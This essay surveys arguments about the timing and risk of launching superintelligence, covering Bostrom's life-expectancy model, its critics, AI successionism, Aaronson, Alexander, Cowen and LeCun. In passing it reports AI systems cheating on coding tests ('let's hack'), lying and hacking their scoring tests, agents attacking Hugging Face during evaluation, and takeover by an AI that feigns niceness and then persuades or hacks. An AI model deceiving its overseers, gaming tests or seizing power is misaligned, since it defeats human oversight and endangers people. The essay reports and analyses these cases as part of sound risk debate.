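Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

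(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%.

If success brings only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit is 33%. The general formula is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (here 1/40).
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (here 1/1,400).
- *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch.

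If life after the launch were twice as good as life now, the limit in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%.

The 97% limit is less relevant to the present debate than it looks. The most pessimistic answer that the Summit on Existential Security published was 95%, so the person who gave it would prefer launching today to never launching, if they accepted Bostrom's assumptions. But even Yudkowsky and Soares don't want a permanent halt, so the disagreement with them is mostly about how long to wait.

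### How long to wait

Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. If developers launch after *t* years, when the risk is *P*, Bostrom's formula for the expected years of life is

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *P*) / *m*₁

The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The rest is the share of people still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that success would bring.

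The table applies this formula to an invented example. The yearly death rate is 1 in 40, the risk today is 20%, and safety research halves that risk in either two years or ten years.

| Choice | Share of people alive at launch | Risk at launch | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100% | 20% | 1,120 |
| Wait two years | 95% | 10% | about 1,200 |
| Wait ten years | 78% | 10% | about 990 |

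Waiting two years is worthwhile because about 5% of people die in that time and lose their chance of a long life, while everyone else's chance rises from 80% to 90%. Waiting ten years for the same improvement is not worthwhile, because 22% of people die first. The losses and gains balance if halving the risk takes just under five years.

In Bostrom's model, safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is only eight months. If it falls by half each year, the best wait is 2.6 years, because waiting achieves more. If it falls by only 1% each year, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch immediately. A high starting risk makes the best wait longer, at almost 14 years if the risk starts at 80% and falls by a tenth each year.

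These waits are probably too short, because the model overestimates how many people would die in the next few years. It uses an annual death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out at about 0.8% a year. The model applies the same rate to everyone every year, whereas most people die when they are old. At the actual rate, about 8% of people would die during a ten-year wait, so waiting ten years to halve the risk would give about 1,170 expected years, more than launching now. In the case where the model's best wait is eight months, using 0.8% in the same formula gives about 11 years. The right answer is somewhat lower, because today's population would die faster as it aged. Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on specific numbers, but this correction changes the recommended delay from a short one to a long one.

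### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If they discount each year by 3%, 1,400 years of life is worth only about 33 years today, while 40 years is worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk of a failed launch then falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also favours waiting longer, because the years that a successful launch would add are mostly far away, while a failed launch would kill people now.

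A better life after the launch favours launching sooner. A large enough improvement reverses the effect of discounting, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for it. But no improvement is large enough to justify launching immediately at every level of risk. When the improvement is enormous, living to see it matters most, and waiting may be safer.

People also tend to value extra years less when they already expect many. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. The table shows the optimal wait in his models when safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

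| Assumptions | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years |
| The same, with extra years worth less to people who expect many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Even the longest wait in the table, 11.3 years, ends in a launch with a 15% chance of killing everyone. On the assumptions in the last row, someone who starts with a 50% risk waits more than eight years and then launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

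The best time to launch also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old probably can't. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose. Bostrom argues that giving the worst-off extra weight in policy, as many ethical theories recommend, generally favours launching earlier.

### Why Bostrom favours a late pause

Bostrom sums up his practical suggestion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely.

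Bostrom expects a pause to be most useful at that point because researchers would have the system they need to make safe. Until then, they can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have an AGI, they could test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. He calls this a "safety windfall" and expects it to run out as researchers solve the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, then 5% for five years, and 2% after that. At these rates, it roughly halves in the first 16 months and falls by less than a quarter over the next five years. The best pause lasts about 16 months if the risk starts at 20%, and about four months if it starts at 5%.

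The benefits can even be a reason to hurry. If AGI is five years away and the risk is 20%, the best course under this model is to build AGI immediately if possible, pause for 16 months, and then launch it almost four years early.

The rates are assumptions. In Amodei's experience, researchers have learned far more from recent models than from those of 2023, which is some evidence for a windfall. But an AGI could deceive the people studying it, and they would have to contain it during the pause. In Bostrom's models, the AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, but a system can be dangerous before its developer deploys it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still undergoing an evaluation.

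A developer also needs a large enough lead to pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use up its lead by pausing, because the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the current lead is only a few months. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is this kind of pause, but it is much shorter than the optimal pauses in his models.

Bostrom is more worried about pauses that governments impose. These might exempt military projects, which would move AI development into secret programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If people pause too early and see no benefit, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that many of his examples describe a pause that fails, which is a reason to design a better one. The objection is partly fair,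 but anyone campaigning for a pause also has to consider what kind of pause is likely to result.

### Objections to the model

#### Future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström was shocked that Bostrom considered only people alive today, since Bostrom's earlier work had made the quadrillions who might live in the future central to the case against extinction. On the forum, Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, compared the person-affecting view to not caring whether you kill other people as long as you avoid death yourself. That comparison is unfair, because the view gives equal weight to everyone alive. Habryka's better argument is that the view would have been a terrible guide for earlier generations. In the simple model, a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is enough to justify risking everyone's life. Any past generation that followed the view and had that chance would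 have taken it, risking the existence of everyone born later, including us.

Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight in a more complicated view, and that working out what each part of such a view implies is useful.

That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the conclusion changes a lot when future people get even a little weight. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. For people willing to give up half, the wait was at least 28 years in every case the reader tested.

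People who care about future generations can still justify some risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole. If other dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by about one percentage point to be worthwhile. Binder adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept even greater risks, so making AI somewhat safer might tempt them to launch it sooner.

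#### Most people would refuse the bet

Häggström imagines asking an ordinary person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He doubts they would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and expects them to think the question is crazy. At 58, Häggström has fewer years left than the average person, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be keener than most to launch early.

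Bostrom's allowance for caution does not fully answer this objection. He takes his measure of caution from research on how people value ordinary lifespans. Without discounting, someone with that degree of caution would still accept a 93% chance of immediate death for a 7% chance of living 1,400 years. Hardly anyone seems likely to agree to that, so either people are confused about what they want or the measure fails for such long lives.

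Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over to argue that life does not lose its value after 70. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This also suggests that these patients valued a year of poor health almost as much as a year of good health. If so, better health alone would add little to the case for launching early, which would have to rest mostly on longer life.

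Another reader asked about a bargain in which superintelligence is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% an average of 1,400 years of life. The simple model treats this as equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the bargain monstrous, but the reader argued that a 97% chance of everyone dying is worse, because the surviving 3% in the bargain could have descendants.

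Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. Some people would also object to such unequal outcomes. He added that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be highly misleading. These replies are convincing, but they appeal to moral considerations that the model leaves out. Häggström wants to include another, which Bostrom does not discuss: whether people have consented to the risk.

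#### The benefits are assumed

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would let people live for 1,400 years. Bostrom said he chose the number somewhat arbitrarily to show that life expectancy could rise even if the risk were quite high. He thinks the number could be far too low, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents or let people back up their minds.

Doubt about the benefits weakens the simple argument, but the argument can still justify a large risk. Suppose a launch that people survive has a 10% chance of bringing them 1,400 years, and otherwise they get the usual 40. The average is then 176 years, and launching is better than never launching if the risk of not surviving is below 77%. If the chance of getting 1,400 years is 1%, the limit falls to about 25%.

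Who gets the benefits matters more. If only 3,000 billionaires received the treatment, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, which would justify almost no risk. Several readers also pointed out that survival could be worse than death. A small group might use superintelligence to control everyone else forever, and the survivors could live for centuries in servitude. Bostrom's calculations assume that a successful launch makes life longer for everyone and at least as good as it is now.

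The benefits might also be available without superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that effective anti-ageing medicine would favour a much longer delay. He calculates that if age-related decline slowed by 90% within five years, people could wait 50 years for safer AI at about the same risk of dying as they now face in less than ten. One reader complained that he models eight schedules for safety research but never estimates how likely such medicine is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, and that AI short of full AGI might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late. The reader still has a point, because the chance of getting such medicine soon affects whether the risk of building superintelligence is worth taking.

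#### People will read a partial model as advice

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", but he also writes, without qualification, that surgery is the appropriate comparison for developing superintelligence. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a more modest one when challenged. When critics object that launching early is reckless, Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one ethical view implies. Häggström dreads policymakers taking the paper literally. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis now and leaving future generations for a later paper, since there might not be time to write the later one.

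Jan Kulveit, another critic, made a similar prediction in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom called the prediction "plausible" and added that he has no particular talent for staying "on message". He thinks trying much harder would destroy whatever value his work has.

Philosophers would publish very little if they had to avoid every argument that someone might misuse, but Bostrom could have stated the qualification about future generations wherever he stated the conclusion, without weakening the argument much. The omission matters because an AI company that wants to move quickly can quote the surgery comparison in one sentence, while explaining what is wrong with it takes several pages.

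### Welcoming replacement by AI

Bostrom sees human extinction as the bad outcome of the gamble. Some people, whom Häggström calls AI successionists, think it could be good for AI to replace humanity. Häggström makes clear that Bostrom is not one of them.

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent years trying to build artificial brains, set out a stark version of this view in his book *The Artilect War* (2005). An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", would be a machine vastly more intelligent than any person. De Garis accepted that artilects might exterminate humanity, and he predicted that a war over whether to build them would kill billions of people. He called the opponents Terrans and the supporters Cosmists. Despite his misgivings, he sided with the Cosmists, who think that creating godlike minds would be humanity's greatest achievement and that giving it up to protect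 humanity would be a cosmic tragedy.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it.

The obvious objection is that replacement might mean killing everyone alive, and the killers' intelligence would not excuse it. Parents who expect their children to outlive them don't expect to be murdered by them. It is also unclear that the successors would be worth having. If training does not let developers choose an AI's goals, nothing ensures that the successors would care about knowledge, beauty or each other. They might not even be conscious, in which case they could fill the galaxy with machinery that nobody would enjoy. A successionist who wants good successors therefore needs to solve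 part of the alignment problem.

Successionists disagree with Bostrom about values but could agree with him about the risk. Suppose he and a Cosmist both put the chance that superintelligence wipes out humanity at 50%, and new evidence raised it to 99%. Under Bostrom's simple model, the best choice would change from launching to never launching, because the risk would exceed the model's 97% threshold. The Cosmist would have no reason to switch, and could feel no alarm, as long as the machines that replaced us were still magnificent. Proof that machines cannot be conscious might change the Cosmist's mind.

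## The view that the danger is real but not terrifying

Bostrom's model can justify a large risk because the potential benefits are so large. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was calm in 2023 because he thought the risk itself was fairly small. He was spending a year at OpenAI, working on ways to make its models safer. Friends who feared AI approved of the work but asked why he didn't seem "more sad and defeated."

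In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

His first explanation was emotional. He retold the case for alarm as a medieval peasant might hear it: an alien may soon be much cleverer than us, its friendliness proves nothing, and we should destroy it before it destroys us. This reminded him of the bullies who had tormented him at school for being clever, and of people who persecuted Jews and intellectuals, and he did not want to be a bully himself.

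But developers are deciding whether to create such a being, not whether to hurt one that already exists. A reader compared choosing not to create one to a couple's decision not to have a child, which wrongs nobody. Aaronson's analogy also gives people a reason to treat an AI fairly but no reason to expect fair treatment in return. He called it an emotional answer to an emotional question, and his other reasons bear more directly on the size of the danger.

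### Does intelligence improve a mind's goals?

Many arguments for catastrophe rely on the orthogonality thesis, that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. An AI might understand moral philosophy better than any person and still care only about making paperclips. Aaronson accepts that such a mind could exist, but thinks it would take some effort to build, because learning usually improves a mind's goals along with its abilities. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, so he calls his alternative the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

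His evidence comes from human history. He credits education with widening people's sympathies and helping to end slavery, and thinks the Allies won the Second World War partly because their better cause attracted better scientists. This is weak evidence even about people. One commenter pointed out that the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany while Stalin was purging intellectuals. Another mentioned Fritz Haber, the brilliant chemist who developed chlorine gas as a weapon in the First World War.

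Yudkowsky raised a more basic problem in the comments. Education tends to push humans in similar directions because they share most of their emotions and much of their culture. He argued that an AI that started with alien desires could reflect on them carefully and still not end up friendly to people. Aaronson replied that he was talking about the minds people are likely to build, not every possible mind. He expected future systems to resemble OpenAI's GPT models and to learn about the world and how they ought to act in it "as part of the same package".

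This is reassuring only if a model that learns about morality from human writing also acts on it, and if later training preserves that tendency. The evidence is mixed. Chatbots mostly behave decently, but the model that wrote "let's hack" before cheating on its coding tests had presumably trained on plenty of writing about honesty. Companies also train agents by rewarding results, which Christiano considers a main source of the danger. Aaronson told one critic that he was far from confident in his argument, and that his analogies only lowered his estimate of the risk.

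Aaronson also expected any serious failure to come with warnings. In April 2023 he told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that AI would learn to deceive people gradually and do it badly at first. Someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, and it produced code with a condition named "not five". Aaronson compared this to a preschooler's level of deceit. If AI jumped straight from harmlessness to a secret plot, he said, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that we were doomed.

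Some warnings have since come, much as he expected. Testers have caught models cheating, and agents attacked Hugging Face while AI was still too weak to threaten humanity's survival. But testers can't catch deception that succeeds, and people have to act on a warning for it to help.

### Orthodox and Reform

Aaronson had set out the wider disagreement a few months earlier in *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), where he jokingly divided people who worry about AI into two religious branches. The Orthodox branch follows Yudkowsky. The Reform branch, which includes Aaronson, has many of the safety researchers in universities and companies. He listed eight differences between them, and these five matter most for how frightened someone should be:

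| Question | Orthodox view | Reform view |
|---|---|---|
| What will decide humanity's future? | What a few elite engineers do in the next decade or two | AI, together with war, climate change and politics |
| What is the main danger? | An AI that deceives people while it works to destroy them | Bad people using AI as a weapon, at least as much as a deceptive AI |
| How fast would disaster come? | Within hours or days of an AI crossing some threshold | Slowly, with decades of warning that people fail to act on |
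| Could an AI take over by intelligence alone? | Yes, it would work out how to get whatever it needed | Not without reliable power, ways to act in the physical world and probably human allies |
| Does research on present models help? | Very little | Yes, it is one of the few ways to learn which ideas work |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied in the comments that Aaronson had caricatured several Orthodox views. He said that even Yudkowsky had often talked about six months rather than hours or days, and that everyone agrees an AI needs electricity and some way to affect the world. He thought a clever AI could get these fairly easily by pretending to be nice, then persuading people or hacking. Another commenter scored himself on the eight points and came out Reform on five, Orthodox on two and neither on one. *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment* objected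 that the labels would only encourage tribal loyalty.

The Reform view justifies less fear if disaster would come slowly enough for people to prevent it, and if an AI would struggle to find power and allies. Both conditions look less likely to hold than they did in 2022, now that Amodei fears a swarm of agents could soon take over the internet. Even a slow disaster is not very comforting. Aaronson compared it to climate change, which people saw coming decades ahead but could not agree to stop.

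#### Fear of human misuse

Worrying about misuse is an odd reason to be calm about an AI takeover, because it adds a second danger without removing the first. It makes a takeover less frightening only if misuse becomes dangerous much earlier and people use the time in between to learn how to control AI. Aaronson expected misuse to become dangerous much earlier. Kokotajlo guessed that the gap would be about a year, with roughly a 5% chance that people would destroy the world with AI during that year. He thought the risk from misaligned AI was a lot higher.

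Aaronson suggested to Filan that work on misuse would help with both dangers, because if developers cannot stop GPT from giving advice on making bombs, they have little hope of aligning something cleverer than themselves. Misuse is the easier problem and so a sensible place to start, but solving it might not be enough. A filter that blocks dangerous requests does little to stop an agent that does something dangerous without being asked, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

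### The dangers humanity faces without AI

Before the recent progress in AI, Aaronson was pessimistic about humanity and thought the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from nuclear war, climate change or something else, was far above 2%. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023) he wrote that he wanted to see whether AI could help.

He also often thinks about the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They were certain they were saving the world, but he thinks they made it more dependent on fossil fuels and so helped cause the climate crisis. People who try to stop AI could make a similar mistake.

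This argument holds only if the other dangers are large and AI would reduce them substantially. Suppose they carry a 10% risk over the century. Building AI would add Aaronson's two percentage points, and it would remove five if it halved the other risk but only one if it cut that risk by a tenth. Aaronson himself wrote that the risk of catastrophe had "certainly not gone down with the rise of AI", and that AI might make the world more volatile.

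The argument is also stronger against giving up AI forever than against delaying it. A 10% risk over a century is about 0.1% a year. Binder's example uses that rate, and in it a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI itself by about one percentage point.

### The Faust parameter

Aaronson also weighed the risk against his curiosity. In *Should GPT exist?* he defined a person's "Faust parameter", named after the scholar of German legend who traded his soul for knowledge, as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, insofar as they have answers. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". He hoped to learn what came before the Big Bang, why anything exists at all, and how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, among other things.

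The 2% is the risk he would accept in exchange for those answers, though some readers took it as his estimate of the danger. Someone who would accept a 2% risk could still believe the real risk was 30% and want AI development to stop. Mowshowitz, for example, thought 2% was a reasonable or even low risk to accept, but that the real risk was much higher.

It is easy to confuse the two because Aaronson's P(doom) was also 2%. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023) he joked that he had worked it out by "rigorous Bayesian methodology". He took the geometric mean of the 50% that his most worried friends might consider sane and the 0.1% that his other friends might:

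√(0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.022

This figure covers only the classic scenario, in which something like a paperclip-making AI destroys humanity. He gave a much higher probability to a catastrophe in which AI plays some causal part, because he expects AI to be involved in almost everything people do.

One commenter called a Faust parameter of 2% "absolutely insane" and asked whether Aaronson would bet his children's lives on it. He answered that the knowledge might let his children live for millions of years, or save them from whatever would otherwise have killed them. This makes his position easier to defend, but he is then accepting the risk for long life as well as knowledge, so his argument depends on the same doubtful assumptions about benefits as Bostrom's model.

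Aaronson also reasoned that an AI smart enough to be terrifying would surely be smart enough to prove deep theorems that people cannot, though he would not want the answers if everyone died immediately afterwards.

### A gambler who stakes everything

In *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Aaronson's example of nuclear power. He agreed that opposing nuclear power had been a mistake, but argued that a faulty reactor does limited damage, while a faulty AI might pretend to work well until there were millions of copies. He did not mention the Faust parameter, but his argument also applies to it.

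Alexander imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can guess a coin flip correctly 75% of the time and doubles any money staked on a correct guess. Each dollar staked becomes $1.50 on average, so staking everything on every flip gives the highest average return. After five flips, that average is about $7,600, but the gambler has a 76% chance of having lost everything. After 50 flips, the chance of having any money left is less than one in a million.

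The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If *p* is the chance of winning and *f* is the fraction staked, the rule for a double-or-nothing bet is to maximise the average logarithm of wealth, which means maximising

*p* × ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*)

The best stake is *f* = 2*p* − 1, which here is half the gambler's money and makes it grow by about 14% per flip in the long run. If the gambler stakes everything, *f* is 1 and the last term becomes minus infinity, because one loss ends the game.

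Alexander thinks technology is usually a great bet, but that pursuing one that could destroy the world means staking everything. If humanity tried ten such technologies and each had an even chance of going well, the chance of surviving them all would be 1 in 1,024. A 2% risk is far smaller, but as in Häggström's example of repeated model releases, it also leads to ruin if people take it often enough:

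| Independent gambles at 2% each | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 35 | 49% |
| 100 | 13% |

This argument is much weaker if humanity takes the gamble only once. The chance of survival is then 98%, and whether that is high enough depends on what people would gain and how much they value it. Read literally, the Kelly rule would still forbid the gamble, because any chance of losing everything makes the average logarithm minus infinity. But it would also have forbidden the first vaccination, which Alexander says carried a minuscule risk of creating a germ that killed everyone, and he accepts risks like that. So his argument is a good reason not to accept a 2% risk every time someone offers a great prize, but it doesn't show that accepting it once would be wrong.

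Nobody knows whether building AI is more like a single gamble or a series of them. It is a single gamble if the first superintelligence either kills everyone or makes the world permanently safe, and a series if every more capable generation brings new dangers.

Not building AGI also carries risk. One Astral Codex Ten reader pointed out that a tiny risk from AI should hardly matter to someone who expects a 10% chance that nuclear war destroys civilisation in the next century. If other dangers carried a 0.1% risk each year and AI would remove them all, the risk avoided would offset a one-time 2% risk from building AI in about 20 years. Alexander also thought that a world where nobody ever tried to create AI would be "pretty depressing".

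### Is uncertainty a reason for calm?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks nobody can know enough about the future to justify this kind of calculation. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He suspects that people talk themselves into fear because it is easier to describe how AI could destroy a society than how a changed society would hold together.

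Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023); MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. He summarised Cowen's argument as "we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine". He countered that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect.

He considered three ways to rescue Cowen's argument:

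- **Past inventions did not kill everyone.** Alexander answered that more intelligent human species had replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, which suggests the opposite. The choice of comparison decides the answer.
- **Extinction is only one of many possibilities.** The aliens might be traders, missionaries or scientists, but listing more possibilities does not make an attack less likely.
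- **Nobody has proved the danger.** Nobody had proved in early 2020 that the new coronavirus could spread between people, and it could.

The second reply identifies the main weakness in Cowen's reasoning. A hundred routes to extinction could each have a 0.5% probability and still add up to 50%. Cowen is also more agnostic about the dangers than the benefits. He predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which nobody could know if long-term prediction is as hopeless as he says.

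But Alexander treats uncertainty as Cowen's whole case, and Cowen gave other reasons to proceed despite the danger. Cowen thinks the unusually stable period since the Second World War is ending anyway, so refusing AI would not keep people safe. He expects AI to help with other existential risks, doubts that countries could agree to slow down, and would rather America led than China. He also supports work on alignment and has funded some of it. Alexander's starship example does not apply to these reasons, but they also depend on predictions, so radical agnosticism should weaken them too.

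Alexander is wrong to say that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. By that rule, someone who knew nothing about AI would give extinction 50%. But if they divided the future into extinction, stagnation and prosperity and gave each an equal probability, extinction would get 33%. Alexander had just criticised the same mistake, made with a longer list of possibilities. His own estimate was also 33%, which he said came from long thought about the question, but he did not explain his reasoning in his reply.

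Further or Alternatively's blog post *AI risks* (2023) reports that Cowen soon answered Alexander. It also gives a better reason for calm than ignorance, namely that computers had become vastly more capable without showing any sign of resisting people, and it compares them to very sharp knives. This was real evidence in 2023, but the attack on Hugging Face has since made it much weaker, because the AI agents involved caused harm without a person directing them to.

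*Wizards and prophets of AI* suggests that people like Cowen and Yudkowsky disagree most deeply about how much anyone can know about the subject. They may not need to settle that before acting. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner rejects both halting AI and charging ahead, and wants an alignment programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid vaccines quickly. Someone with no idea whether AI is dangerous could still support such a programme.

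### How Aaronson's view has changed

Aaronson once relied on uncertainty himself, saying in a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky that for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI* he concluded that he had asked for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, not from those who expected things to stay much the same. Cowen does not make quite this mistake, since he expects enormous change, but he too asks more of people who predict disaster.

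The same year, Aaronson was unconvinced by an open letter calling for a pause in training more powerful models. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*, he found "a few too many gaps" in the story leading from training GPT-5 to the sudden death of his children. He could just as easily imagine GPT-5 leading to the world being saved. OpenAI has since released GPT-5, and neither has happened. In *Quips are what I've got*, also from 2023, he wrote that he had no belief system for deciding questions as large as whether AI progress should pause.

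By 2025 he was more definite. After reading a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote a post recommending it. He noted that AI systems had begun to lie to people to achieve a goal and to hack the tests used to score them, as Yudkowsky had warned. Companies were racing each other and abandoning their safety commitments. He thought a reader who agreed with only a quarter of the book should still want governments to be more cautious, and that citizens should pressure governments that refused. In the comments he asked for more AI safety regulation and more alignment research. He wished he had reached this position earlier.

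He was still much less confident of doom than the book's authors. He doubted that an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the way that matters in practice. He also thought there must be practical obstacles to an AI inventing self-replicating machines that consume the Earth's surface within days. He kept some of his main reasons for thinking catastrophe unlikely, but became surer that people should act to prevent it. These positions are consistent, because even a 2% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

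The difference between stopping and the "extreme caution" Aaronson recommended in 2023 is also less clear now. When a reader asked what he meant, Aaronson said he hoped it would at least match what Paul Christiano would consider regular caution. In November 2026 Christiano said the labs should immediately stop their work on better algorithms.

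## The view that extinction is not a serious prospect

Aaronson thinks a 2% risk is reason enough for more regulation. Other well-known researchers think extinction is too remote, or too poorly explained, to plan around. Yann LeCun thinks good engineering can make AI safe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly and stay under ordinary human control. Gary Marcus thinks AI is dangerous but that nobody has shown how it would kill everyone.

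Most people outside the field are probably less scared than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe anyone can or will build superintelligence, as The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* suggests. Few of them firmly believe it would go well.

### LeCun's comparison with jet engines

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and has since founded the company AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also has "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents ran out of control, because he considers them "totally preventable". He thinks paranoia has led some people in the labs to make poor decisions.

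In 2023, before those incidents, he argued that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (Fortune, 2023). Nobody could have answered, because nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and engineers later made it extremely reliable. If he is right, the lack of a proven safety theory is no cause for alarm, because people usually develop a theory of how to make a machine safe as they develop the machine.

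LeCun's comparison with jets explains why there is no safety theory yet, but it doesn't show that building AGI without one will be safe. Engineers made jets reliable partly by studying the ones that failed. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would not survive a similar failure of a superintelligence, so LeCun also needs a reason to expect that early failures will be small.

According to the Korean news site iNews24, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so an AI with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule over people. He also said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity. He thinks that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already gathered, and that going further will take a new kind of system that can understand its surroundings and predict what comes next.

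Progress in a single field can be very fast. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares's institute published as an introduction to the danger, points out that within about a year AI went from never beating even the weakest professional Go players to never losing a match to the best. LeCun could reply that Go, unlike the physical world, has fixed rules and lets a program practise against itself millions of times. But his two exceptions, mathematics and software, make up most of AI research. If AI can improve itself mainly through those two skills, gradual progress elsewhere would not slow it down much.

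LeCun's claim that accidents are preventable is reassuring only if the people in charge prevent them, and he told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Someone who agrees with him about the labs, but thinks they may soon build something dangerous, has reason to be frightened. LeCun is therefore calm mostly because he has doubts about how capable present systems can become.

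### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world over decades, through products people choose to adopt, and that nobody should think of it as a new species. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. O'Donovan's team used the same phrase for the outlook of most researchers it surveyed.

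"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of better AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption, and argues that the later stages are slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Adoption is even slower in medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill people. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it could flag a case after treatment had begun.

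Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to affect. They argue that a hospital or an army would not hand an important decision to a system that had not worked reliably on less important ones. An AI that took its instructions as literally as the imaginary paperclip maker would fail at small jobs long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. People could also add ordinary safeguards, such as narrow permissions, audits and automatic shut-offs. They doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion, skills it would probably need to seize power. They regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

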